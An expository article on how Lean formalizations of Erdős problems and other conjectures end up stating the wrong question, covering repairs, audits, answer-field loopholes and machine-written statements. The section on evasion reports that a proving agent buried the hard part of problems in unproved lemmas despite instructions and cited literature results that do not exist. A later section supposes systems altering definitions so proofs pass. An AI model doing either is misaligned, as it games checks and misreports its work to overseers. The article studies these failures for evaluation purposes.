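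Problem 944 is an example of a misplaced quantifier. It asks whether, for every *k* ≥ 4 and *r* ≥ 1, there is a graph that needs *k* colors and meets other conditions.

- Before: for a given set of vertices *V*, and for every *k* and *r*, there is a suitable graph on *V*.
- After: for every *k* and *r*, there is a set of vertices *V* and a suitable graph on *V*.

A graph on *n* vertices never needs more than *n* colors, so no finite *V* works for every *k*. Nobody could therefore have proved the old version, even if the answer to Erdős's question is yes.

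An implicit convention caused the error in Problem 58 from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem takes two sets *A* and *B* of whole numbers from 1 to *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members, and asks whether some sum of a member of *A* and a member of *B* must be composite. The old formal version covered every positive *N*. For *N* = 1, both sets must be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green intended the question only for sufficiently large *N*, as number theorists would assume, and the repaired version includes that condition.

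The types overlap somewhat. The hypothesis of Erdős Problem 128 is that every induced subgraph on at least half the vertices has many edges, but the website the library used as its source left out "induced". An induced subgraph keeps all the edges between its vertices. Without that word, a subgraph can keep the vertices and drop every edge, so no graph satisfies the hypothesis and the statement is vacuous. The maintainers classify the omission as an implicit convention, but they point out that Erdős's own paper includes the word, which would make it a reporting error.

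### How Problem 978 changed

Repeated attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 eventually changed the informal problem. It concerns a polynomial *f* of degree *k* that has integer coefficients and is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't factor into simpler polynomials. A number is *m*-power-free if no prime's *m*th power divides it, so 12 is 3-power-free but not 2-power-free. The original question was whether *f*(*n*) is (*k* − 2)-power-free for infinitely many *n*.

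An early formal version in the library's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, allowed every degree above 2 and required that no prime's (*k* − 1)th power divide all values of *f*. The polynomial *n*³ + 2 is a counterexample. It is irreducible, and it meets the condition because its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which have no common prime factor. For *k* = 3, the question is whether *f*(*n*) is 1-power-free. Only 1 and −1 are 1-power-free, but *n*³ + 2 is at least 2 for every natural number *n*.

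In a later version, Google DeepMind required the leading coefficient to be positive and the degree to be greater than 3 and not a power of two. Powers of two need special treatment because for those degrees 2^(*k*−1) can divide every value of *f*.

The later version recorded the answer as true, but as stated it is false. Take

*f*(*x*) = *x*(*x* + 1)(*x* + 2)(*x* + 3)(*x* + 4) + 8,

which is irreducible and has degree 5. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 120, and therefore by 8, so 8 divides every value of *f*. Since 8 is 2³, no value is 3-power-free, which is what the question requires for *k* = 5. The condition on (*k* − 1)th powers doesn't exclude this polynomial, because *f*(0) = 8 and no prime's fourth power divides 8.

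The current informal wording keeps the restrictions on *k* and closes this gap by requiring that, for every prime *p*, some value of *f* is not divisible by *p*^(*k*−2). This is a better question than the original, which was false if read literally. A formalizer who copied the original wording exactly would have produced a misformalization, since Erdős surely didn't intend the trivial cases.

Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what it means. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent that writes Lean proofs, solved a version of Green's Problem 57 in which certain functions take real values. Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex values. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent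 proved that the counterexample is correct.

### Review by people and provers

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the library. Before the first release, Mathlib maintainers and other formalization experts also audited the initial problems. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most recent submissions involve AI tools. Reviewers now use language models to compare each statement with its source, and before accepting a submission, they run AlphaProof on it to catch errors.

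Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute* says that anyone who adds a new definition should also add basic tests for it. The library has 2,144 test statements, nearly all with proofs. A test that *x* + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition. Tests of definitions are less useful for errors like the one in Green's Problem 58, where every definition was correct but the statement covered too many values of *N*.

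After the library accepts a statement, provers regularly try to prove or disprove it, and the maintainers inspect the successful attempts. They report that these mainly reveal misformalizations. Provers have also found errors in the informal texts. For example, Firsching (2025), one of the maintainers, reports that AlphaProof used the numbers 10,003 and 10,005 to disprove a remark attached to Erdős Problem 730.

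Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems that the library had at the time. It solved nine, and experts on the team checked each solved statement against the original conjecture. For Problem 125 and part of Problem 741, the agent's first proofs relied on one reading of "density", and the informal problems now specify the kind of density. The agent solved the clarified versions too.

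### Fourteen errors in 100 statements

The maintainers have also audited a fixed sample of 100 statements, which they had drawn at random from everything in the library except the open conjectures. They combined fixes that people had already made with manual checks and checks by language models, and found 14 unfaithful statements:

- Seven had small changes of meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.
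- Four were impossible to prove.
- Three were weakened, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut.

This error rate is low for a benchmark, and far below the 56% that *Ground False* found in ProofNet. The unprovable statements limit a perfect prover to 96%, and the weakened ones can add at most three points to a score. The maintainers make corrections only in new versions of the sample and leave old versions unchanged so that scores remain comparable.

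An audit found 14 errors in a sample of 100 statements, but the rate may be higher among open conjectures, which the audit didn't cover and where errors are harder to find. The sample included 43 test statements and small lemmas about definitions, which are short and usually have proofs. If all 43 were faithful, the 14 errors were among the other 57, a rate of about 25%. The maintainers also describe 14 as a lower bound.

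The seven "small changes" would also matter more in a library of open conjectures. A slightly different benchmark problem still tests the prover if it is equally difficult, but a prover given a slightly different conjecture could do years' worth of mathematics without answering the question that was posed.

The 291 repairs cover only the errors that somebody found, and some kinds are much easier to find than others. A prover quickly exposes a statement that is trivially true or false. If an error turns one hard problem into another, provers fail on it as they would on the original, so the failure doesn't reveal the error. The shares in the table therefore describe the errors that the library's checks can catch. Errors in the source may be more common than their share of the repairs (16 of 291), since finding them usually requires knowing the problem's history.

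Counting solved conjectures raises a related difficulty. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a Gemini-based system formalize 492 open conjectures from the OEIS. AlphaProof Nexus had to prove the first few terms of each sequence from its formal definition before it could attempt the conjecture. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be faithful and new. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose language models, and the best solved 147 on a budget of $50 each.

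Adamczewski did not check the statements further, and writes that some are probably misformalized and that those are likely to be easier. If so, the error rate for the whole library understates the rate among its solved conjectures. For illustration, if 5% of the 492 statements were wrong and the model solved 90% of those, about 22 of its 147 solutions, or 15%, would be for the wrong question. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the errors probably help all of them about equally.

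### Questions that ask for an answer

Many research problems ask for a number, a set, or a yes-or-no answer, but a Lean theorem must state a claim. Someone therefore has to turn the question into a claim, and *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this step can go badly wrong.

The simplest method is to write the answer into the theorem. That works for solved problems, but for an open problem the writer would have to guess the answer, and a wrong guess makes the theorem false.

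Another method is to claim only that an answer exists. For a yes-or-no question such as whether some integer *n* satisfies *n*² + 1 = 0, the theorem would be "such an integer exists, or no such integer exists". The law of the excluded middle makes every statement of the form "*P* or not *P*" true, so a prover can prove the theorem in one line without finding out which half is true.

The same trick works for sets. Suppose the question is which real numbers satisfy *x*² − 4 = 0. A theorem might claim that there is a set *S* containing exactly these numbers. The prover can prove it by defining *S* as "the set of real *x* with *x*² − 4 = 0", without finding 2 and −2.

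Formal Conjectures avoids the first problem by stating *P* itself for a yes-or-no question. A prover can prove *P* or its negation, and either result answers the question. For other questions, the library uses a separate answer field. If the problem is to find the smallest number with some property, one definition contains a placeholder for the number, and the theorem states that this number is the smallest. The solver has to fill in the number and prove the theorem.

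Putting the placeholder in a definition rather than inside the theorem lets evaluators hide a known answer without touching the theorem. The definition also fixes what kind of number the answer must be. Without that, a solver could complete "1 / 2 * 2 = ?" with the rational number 1 or the natural number 0, because Lean would interpret the left side to match, and 1 / 2 is 0 in the natural numbers. But many provers may only write proofs and can't edit definitions, as Hirtz and colleagues point out.

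An answer field has the same weakness as the fill-in condition in miniF2F-v2, because a solver can answer by repeating the question. If the problem asks which numbers *n* have property *P*, the solver can enter "the set of *n* with property *P*", and Lean will accept the proof. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the library's page in Lean's package index, acknowledges this example and leaves judging whether an answer is meaningful outside the project's scope. Asking for a single number doesn't solve the problem, because a solver can enter "the smallest *n* with property *P*" as a Lean expression and then only has to prove that such an *n* exists.

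The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, unless the usual axioms of mathematics leave it undecided. The library's statement lets the solver supply the value, so a solver could enter "the number of colors the plane needs" and give a trivial proof. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced it with three conjectures, one for each value, which a solver must prove or disprove. This removes the loophole, but it works only when people have already narrowed the answer to a short list.

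Hirtz and colleagues suggest requiring the solver to produce an explicit list instead of a set. A solver can't directly turn a description into a list, so for *x*² − 4 = 0 it should have to write down 2 and −2. This requirement works only for questions with finitely many answers, and a solver can get around it with Lean's axiom of choice. The solver can prove that the equation has finitely many solutions, which is true of every quadratic, and then define its list as "some list of exactly those solutions". Forbidding the axiom would prevent this, but much of Mathlib depends on the axiom.

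Somebody therefore has to judge whether an answer is informative, and the maintainers leave this to mathematicians or to AI systems that can reason about mathematics well enough. A fixed rule about the form of an answer is unlikely to replace their judgment, because the same expression can be an advance on one problem and a restatement of another. For example, an infinite sum is a useful answer if nobody had a formula before, but not if the problem was to evaluate that sum.

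## Erdős problems where the machine proof settled something other than the question

Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website lists more than 1,200 problems from Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes worded a problem ambiguously, and that Bloom then worked out the most sensible version. Researchers could ask Ben Green what he meant by Problem 57 on his list, but Erdős died in 1996. A Lean statement can therefore match the website exactly and still miss the question Erdős had in mind.

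### Problem 124 and the number 1

Problem 124 is about sums of powers. Choose some whole numbers, all at least 3, and call them bases. For each base *d*, work out 1/(*d* − 1). The problem requires these fractions to add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now list the powers of each base:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once.

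In late 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran the company's prover Aristotle on the Lean statement of an Erdős problem in Formal Conjectures, and Aristotle proved it within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the answer follows from a known result, Brown's criterion.

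Brown's criterion applies to an increasing list of whole numbers that starts with 1. If no number on the list exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list.

To apply the criterion, we merge the powers of all the bases into one list and let *x* be any entry after the first. For each base *d*, the powers listed before *x* are 1, *d*, *d*² and so on, and the next power is at least *x*. By the formula for a geometric series, the listed powers of *d* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Summing over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. So *x* is at most one more than the sum of the earlier entries, as the criterion requires.

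The version in a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li is much harder because the sums can't use the number 1 or, more generally, any power whose exponent is below a chosen minimum. Removing the 1s lowers every running total by the number of bases, so the argument above no longer shows that Brown's criterion is met. The bases must also have no common factor. If they were all even, every sum would be even.

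Tao's account of the result and the one in *Formal Conjectures* seem to conflict because they compare different texts. Tao compared the wording on the website with the 1996 paper and described a problem with a hypothesis missing. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* compared the Lean statement with the website and reported that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof didn't use.

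Both discrepancies made the problem easier. The website omitted a condition that restricts which powers a sum may use, and the Lean theorem included an extra hypothesis that a prover could assume. Aristotle's proof didn't rely on that hypothesis, so it fully answers the website's version of the question, but not the 1996 version.

In a comment that Mindplex quotes, Alexeev called the Lean statement "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page". He was careful to claim only a match with the page, without saying what Erdős meant.

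Erdős may not have meant the harder question. In a comment in the Zulip Chat Archive, Bloom writes that the easy version comes from two fairly obscure 1997 problem collections by Erdős alone. Erdős may have had the hard version in mind and miswritten it, but Bloom calls this pure speculation. As a reason for doubt, he notes that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which suggests that its four authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős could have posed the easy version deliberately, believing it to be hard.

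Bloom also warns against reading much into the 30 years the problem was open. He had put it on the site without trying to solve it himself.

### Problem 728 as first written

The wording of Problem 728 was worse, because taken literally it had a one-line answer. It fixes two positive constants, *C* and ε, and asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* both larger than ε*n*, that satisfy two conditions:

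- *a*! · *b*! divides *n*! · (*a* + *b* − *n*)!
- *a* + *b* > *n* + *C* log *n*

If *a* = *b* = *n*, then *a* + *b* − *n* = *n*, so the first condition is that *n*! · *n*! divides itself. The second becomes *n* > *C* log *n*, which is true for every large *n*. This works for any ε below 1.

The library's first Lean version also covered larger values of ε, but those are no harder. With *n* = 1, *a* = *m* and *b* = *m* + 1, the first condition requires that *m*! · (*m* + 1)! divide (2*m*)!. It always does, and the quotient is a Catalan number. The second condition also holds because log 1 = 0, and *m* can be arbitrarily large.

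The repaired version in *Formal Conjectures* covers only sufficiently small ε and adds an upper limit on the gap *a* + *b* − *n*, which must lie between *C* log *n* and *C*′ log *n* for any two constants *C* < *C*′. If *a* = *b* = *n*, the gap is *n*, which is far above the limit once *n* is large.

The repaired version requires only one triple (*a*, *b*, *n*) for each pair of constants, although the intended question is about infinitely many. It still implies that infinitely many exist, because the range from *C* to *C*′ can be divided into infinitely many separate ranges and the statement applied to each. These triples are all different, since the gap divided by log *n* lies in a different range for each.

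### Three days in January

Nat Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on January 4, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an informal argument, and Aristotle had formalized it. But the problem's statement on the website was vague, and nobody could tell whether Barreto's version was the one Erdős intended. Participants in the website's forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result.

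They also settled on how the problem should be stated. On January 5, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. The model answered yes, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on January 6.

The new theorem shows that, for any constants 0 < *C*₁ < *C*₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many triples (*a*, *b*, *n*) for which the divisibility holds, *a* and *b* both lie between ε*n* and (1 − ε)*n*, and the gap lies between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n*. For example, the divisibility holds for *a* = 7, *b* = 5 and *n* = 10, where the gap is 2 and 10! · 2! divided by 7! · 5! is 12.

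The proof is nontrivial. It sets *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, where *k* is the gap. The required divisibility then means that the binomial coefficient (*m* + *k* choose *k*) divides (2*m* choose *m*). By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of a prime *p* in the second coefficient is the number of carries in adding *m* to itself in base *p*. So it is enough to find an *m* that produces many carries for every small prime, while none of the numbers from *m* + 1 to *m* + *k* is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Larger primes require no further conditions, and a counting argument shows that suitable values of *m* exist.

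Some people at first thought the second proof had relied on a human's mathematical observation. Barreto said it had not, and Tao vouched for this. A forum participant, KoishiChan, searched for an earlier solution and found none. Sothanaphan describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. On January 11 the number theorist Carl Pomerance replied to the forum that an extension of his own earlier method should give a similar result, and he then wrote one up.

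### Who decided what Problem 728 meant

The forum chose the question in about a day. Sothanaphan thanks eight participants in the discussion, including Tao, Bloom, Alexeev and Barreto, as well as Moritz Firsching, one of the maintainers of Formal Conjectures. The participants had seen the first proof, but the second did not exist yet, so they could not have fitted the question to the proof that eventually settled it. However, they knew what GPT-5.2 Pro's method could do, and two of them had a stake in the result, since Barreto had announced the proof and Alexeev works for Harmonic.

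There is good evidence that they chose well. Erdős had proved that if *a*! · *b*! divides *n*! alone, which is a stronger condition, then *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by at most a constant times log *n*. The natural next question is whether the extra factor (*a* + *b* − *n*)! lets the gap exceed every fixed multiple of log *n*. The trivial solutions with *a* = *b* = *n* do not address that question.

The answer also probably doesn't depend much on exactly how the forum amended the problem. Sothanaphan suggests excluding the trivial solutions by requiring *a* and *b* to be at most (1 − ε)*n*, while the library's repair limits the gap instead. The theorem satisfies both requirements. Tao observed that the same method allows much larger gaps, up to exp(*c*√(log *n*)) for some small constant *c*, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log *n*.

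Alexeev's later work on the Hopf problem required no such choice. The problem asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that small pieces of it can be given complex coordinates that fit together smoothly. After Levent Alpöge announced in 2026 that it does, Alexeev published a formal proof that settled the statement already in Formal Conjectures, as had happened with the Jacobian conjecture.

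### Problem 918 and an equals sign

Problem 918 is about infinite graphs. The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colors needed to color its vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes, and a set of size ℵ₀ is countable, like the whole numbers. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has a much smaller chromatic number.

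Erdős defined "much smaller" differently in the two sources. In 1968, he and András Hajnal used "at most ℵ₀" and considered only induced subgraphs. In his own 1969 paper, he used "exactly ℵ₀" and left out "induced", which the website also omits. An internal draft of the Lean statement used "exactly ℵ₀".

With "exactly" in the statement, no such graph can exist. As in Problem 128, an ordinary subgraph can drop every edge and so need only one color. Requiring the subgraphs to be induced doesn't help. Suppose some induced subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices needs exactly ℵ₀ colors. Countably many colors then cover ℵ₁ vertices, so some color appears on ℵ₁ of them. No edge joins two vertices of that color, so they form an induced subgraph that needs only one color.

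*Formal Conjectures* reports that commenters on the website found a trivial solution for ordinary subgraphs and that AlphaProof found one for induced subgraphs. The maintainers then went back to the 1968 paper and changed "exactly ℵ₀" to "at most ℵ₀". This change makes the word "induced" unnecessary, because removing edges never increases the number of colors a graph needs.

### Nine statements out of 353

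Individual cases like these don't show how often provers settle the wrong question. That rate is easier to estimate from a fixed set of problems, and the closest example is the AlphaProof Nexus run, which produced nine results from 353 Erdős statements. Each success cost a few hundred dollars. Tsoukalas and colleagues didn't choose which statements to attempt.

The nine statements, about 2.5% of the 353, belong to only seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the seven and judged that the agent had unambiguously resolved four.

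| Problem | What the agent settled | Status when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | A certain set of sums has lower density zero | Resolved |
| 152 | Large Sidon sets (whose pairwise sums all differ) have many isolated sums | Resolved |
| 846 | An infinite point set with a certain property about lines exists | Resolved |
| 26 | A weaker conjecture than Erdős's is false | Resolved |
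| 741 | Both parts, with "density" read as upper density in part (i) | Marked as solved, but one reading of part (i) is open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

The first four problems account for four of the 353 statements, or 1.1%. Neither percentage is a success rate per problem, because the library often splits a problem into parts or adds variants.

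Problem 26 is on the list although the agent disproved a weaker conjecture by Gérald Tenenbaum instead of working on Erdős's own question. The mismatch did no harm, because disproving the weaker claim also disproves the stronger one.

Problem 12 concerns infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. One question is whether the number of members up to *N* can stay above some fixed multiple of √*N*. Another is whether it can grow almost as fast as *N*, meaning faster than *N*^(1−ε) for every ε > 0. The agent proved that both are possible, but the second answer implies the first, so these two of the nine results are effectively one. After the researchers published the proofs, somebody noticed that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered both questions. The third question, whether the reciprocals can add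 up to infinity, was still open, and Tsoukalas and colleagues think it is difficult.

Problem 138 concerns the van der Waerden numbers. The number *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* for which every coloring of the numbers 1 to *N* with two colors contains *k* equally spaced numbers of the same color. The main question is whether *W*(*k*)^(1/*k*) grows without limit. The agent proved that the difference *W*(*k* + 1) − *W*(*k*) grows without limit, which is a much weaker result. For example, the differences between successive squares also grow without limit, but the *k*th root of *k*² tends to 1. Adamczewski and Bloom chose the main question for their own benchmark. Where a problem contained several candidate questions, they picked the one that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest.

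### What "density" means in Problem 741

The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the share of all whole numbers that it contains. It is defined as the limit, as *N* grows, of the number of members up to *N* divided by *N*, if that limit exists.

The set of numbers beginning with the digit 1 has no natural density, because the share of such numbers up to N never approaches a limit as N grows. The share is exactly one ninth when N is 99, 999 or 9,999, and about five ninths when N is 199, 1,999 or 19,999. The set does have a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9.

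Part (i) of Problem 741 starts with a set *A* for which *A* + *A*, the set of all sums of two members, has positive density. It asks whether one can always split *A* into two parts, *A*₁ and *A*₂, so that *A*₁ + *A*₁ and *A*₂ + *A*₂ both have positive density too. The answer depends on the kind of density:

- For natural density, the agent proved that the answer is no.
- For upper density, it proved that the answer is yes.
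- For lower density, the question was still open when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote.

Density appears in both the assumption and the conclusion, so choosing the hardest reading wouldn't obviously settle what Erdős meant. Reading "density" as lower density makes the conclusion harder to prove, but it also strengthens the assumption.

For Problem 741, the natural-density proof came first because the Lean statement used that reading. The website then changed its wording to "upper density". Calling the problem solved is reasonable if people accept this wording, but a mathematician who thinks Erdős meant lower density would have to call part (i) open.

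Problem 125 had the same ambiguity, but its answer is the same on both readings. It concerns the sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Problem 124 would produce the same sums from bases 3 and 4, but these bases fall just short of its condition because 1/2 + 1/3 is only 5/6. The agent proved that the set of these sums has lower density zero. This also rules out a positive natural density, which would have to equal the lower density.

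Tsoukalas and colleagues write that the agent identified "several misformalizations in the literature", and describe the two density cases. "Several" is too vague to show what share of the agent's accepted proofs answered the wrong question. Estimating that share would require knowing how many proofs the experts rejected before arriving at the nine.

Other counts of AI results on Erdős problems are harder to interpret. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project that used AI to screen 700 problems marked as open on Bloom's website. The AI worked in ordinary language, and human experts evaluated the results. The project reported 13 successes, but some were solutions that the AI had found in the existing literature. Nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were really open.

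Of 100 open statements sampled at random from Formal Conjectures, the maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Three of those turned out to have been settled in the literature already.

### Did the provers exploit anything?

People often say that a prover "exploited" a misformalization, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues say of the CombiBench proof. The word implies that the prover could have worked on the intended question but chose an easier one. A prover that receives only the formal statement cannot make that choice, because nothing in its input indicates what the author meant. A prover that also receives the informal problem might be able to.

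Both the website and the Lean statement of Problem 124 omitted the condition that makes the problem hard, so "misformalized" doesn't fit this case, and comparing the two would not have revealed the omission. Aristotle proved what Alexeev asked it to prove. The flaw went back to papers published almost three decades earlier, and Tao says that nobody had noticed it before the proof.

The density cases don't fit it either, although the agent may have had both the informal problem and the Lean statement. Files in Formal Conjectures include the informal problem as a comment above the Lean theorem, and AlphaProof Nexus uses a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can read such comments. But the agent can edit only marked parts of the file, and a separate tool checks that the theorem hasn't changed. The agent therefore had to use natural density, which the person who wrote the Lean statement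 had chosen.

The agent could still have pointed out the ambiguity, but its instructions gave it little reason to. The full prompt for the study's basic agent includes an instruction to keep going until no `sorry` is left, but none to check whether the statement looks right. It even includes, as encouragement, the story of George Dantzig, who solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. That may be good advice for finding proofs, but it is bad advice for spotting misformalizations, because a famous problem that turns out to be as easy as homework should make a prover suspicious.

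In Problem 918 AlphaProof did exactly what the maintainers run it for, so "exploited" would be an odd word for its success.

There is no sign that anyone avoided a harder question in the first proof of Problem 728, though it is the best candidate for such a case. GPT-5.2 Pro worked in ordinary language, and either the model or Barreto had to choose one reading of a vague problem. The forum hadn't yet agreed on the intended version, and once it had, the model extended its argument within a day.

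Tsoukalas and colleagues observed something closer to evasion in failed attempts. Their agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma, which restated the target in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved with `sorry`. It did this even when explicitly told not to. In other attempts, it relied on unproved lemmas that it described as established results from the literature, but the researchers found that no such results existed.

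Those attempts involved no misformalization, and Lean caught them all because `sorry` is easy to detect. But they are a reason to be careful with provers that can choose how to read a question. An agent that avoids the hard part of a problem even when its instructions forbid this might also choose an easy reading of an ambiguous problem, and Lean would accept the resulting proof.

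## Machine proofs whose statement was also written by a machine

In the Erdős cases where a prover worked in Lean, somebody had usually written the statement beforehand. Many newer systems write the definitions and the statement as well as the proof. If such a system can't find a proof, it can change the definitions or the statement.

Suppose a system has to formalize and prove a theorem that every stable network eventually settles down. Mathlib has no definition of a stable network, so the system writes one, but then fails to prove the theorem. It could look for a better proof, or it could add a clause to the definition, for example that the network's state stops changing after some point. With that clause, the theorem follows in one line and Lean accepts it. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to cheat, because a better proof and the added clause both turn an error message into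 a success, and Lean doesn't check whether the definition assumes what the theorem was supposed to prove.

Comparator doesn't help here. If the prover also wrote the challenge file, Comparator confirms only that the prover proved the statement it had chosen.

When a system writes both the statement and the proof, errors that weaken the statement are more likely to survive than errors that make it false. The system can't prove a false statement, so it gets stuck and has to revise something. A weakened or vacuous statement is easier to prove than the intended one, so nothing prompts a revision.

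### Empty statements from a textbook

For *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had six AI systems translate the 1,966 exercises of a graduate algebra textbook into Lean statements, without proofs. Five systems had one attempt at each exercise. The sixth, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5, received Lean's error messages and retried until its code compiled or it ran out of attempts.

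The researchers searched the output of the five single-attempt systems for 11 suspicious patterns. One is a theorem whose conclusion is just `True`, a proposition that Lean can always prove, so the theorem retains none of the exercise's content. Another is an existence claim with no condition attached, such as "there is an *x* such that `True`".

| Model | Declarations written | Conclusion is `True` | Unconstrained existence claim | Share matching any pattern |
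|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4,679 | 12 | 54 | 1.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 3,858 | 3 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 2,334 | 0 | 66 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3,340 | 5 | 27 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 2,009 | 85 | 2 | 4.6% |

GPT-5 also defined a concept as `True` 14 times. This is harder to spot because the theorem that uses the concept looks normal and the problem is in the definition.

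These percentages are small because a text search finds only blatant cases. The researchers also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, compare each file with its exercise. It rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files faithful and most of the rest partly faithful. Nobody calibrated these ratings against experts' judgments, and the researchers use them only to compare systems. Lee and colleagues report a similar problem in building the FormalMath benchmark, where they rejected 60.7% of the statements that compiled because the meaning was wrong.

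The results for Codex suggest that revising a statement until Lean accepts it improves compilation much more than faithfulness. Codex produced at least one statement that compiled for 95.5% of the exercises, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5 with a single attempt. But the share of files judged faithful was only 51.2%, compared with 45.1% for GPT-5. The judge found fewer wrong mathematical objects in Codex's files, but more conclusions that were too weak (17% of files, up from about 10%). The share judged vacuous rose from 2.2% to 4.6%.

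That is what one would expect if some revisions removed content to get rid of errors. But Codex also produced 181 more files than GPT-5, probably for harder exercises, and those alone could account for the additional weak and vacuous statements. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, so current models may well do better.

One exercise asks for a proof that, for a discrete valuation ring *R* with maximal ideal *M*, the quotient *M*ⁿ/*M*ⁿ⁺¹ is a one-dimensional vector space over the field *R*/*M*. Mathlib has everything needed to state this. None of the single-attempt systems produced code that compiled. Codex's code compiled, but its statement left out the defining property of a discrete valuation ring and had the wrong quantifiers.

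The researchers' own published version is still weaker than the exercise. It says that *some* way of multiplying elements of the quotient by elements of *F* makes the quotient a one-dimensional vector space, while the exercise means the multiplication that comes from the ring. If *F* is the real numbers, the axiom of choice implies that the plane and the line are isomorphic as additive groups, so a quotient that was two-dimensional under the ring's multiplication would also satisfy the formal statement. Every statement in the released dataset has the approval of at least two of the project's mathematicians, so careful people can miss this kind of weakness too.

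### Three false statements in a learning theory library

Statistical learning theory studies how well a model fitted to some data will do on new data. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) describe building a Lean library of about 30,000 lines for this theory in roughly 500 hours of supervised work. People designed the proof strategies, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the proofs.

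Three wrong statements survived several rounds in which the AI reviewed its own work:

- One was a bound that needed control over a ratio of covering numbers. The covering number *N*(ε) is the fewest balls of radius ε that cover a set. The statement assumed that this number is finite for every ε, which does not limit how much it grows between radius 2ε and radius ε.
- One claimed that at least one of several alternatives always holds, although for some parameter values none does.
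- One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. This works if the curve falls steadily from the rectangle's top corner, but this curve could rise again.

The agent proved none of these statements, although the paper introduces the cases as examples of "a successful proof of a false statement". The statements had no proofs, so the agent kept reporting `sorry`. It proposed ever larger rewrites of the surrounding code and never concluded that the statements were wrong. A person discovered the errors by constructing counterexamples.

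Zhang, Lee and Liu sensibly conclude from this that a `sorry` that won't go away is a reason to check the statement again. But a `sorry` only persists when the statement is false or very hard to prove. A statement that is too weak leaves no persistent `sorry`, so a project that relied on this sign would miss the errors most likely to remain in machine-written statements.

Much can depend on a definition that few people read, such as the library's definition of metric entropy. Metric entropy is the logarithm of the covering number, so a set that no finite number of balls can cover should have infinite entropy, but the Lean definition gives it entropy 0. This doesn't affect Dudley's bound, the library's main theorem on the subject, because the theorem assumes that finitely many balls are always enough. Without that assumption, the formula would use 0 where the entropy should be infinite.

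### A number field with nothing in it

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, describes a system that formalizes whole research papers. People supply the paper and a separate file of target statements. One AI agent writes a skeleton of definitions, lemmas and theorems in Lean, with `sorry` in place of every proof. A second agent, which can't edit anything, compares the Lean targets with the statements people supplied. Other agents then prove the lemmas one at a time, and another repairs parts of the skeleton that turn out to be wrong.

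The system formalized all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, and proved 258 lemmas and theorems on the way. Its agents caught several vacuous statements written by other agents. For example, one lemma needed a random process that moves between whole numbers without increasing a certain weight, but as first stated, a process that never moves would have satisfied it.

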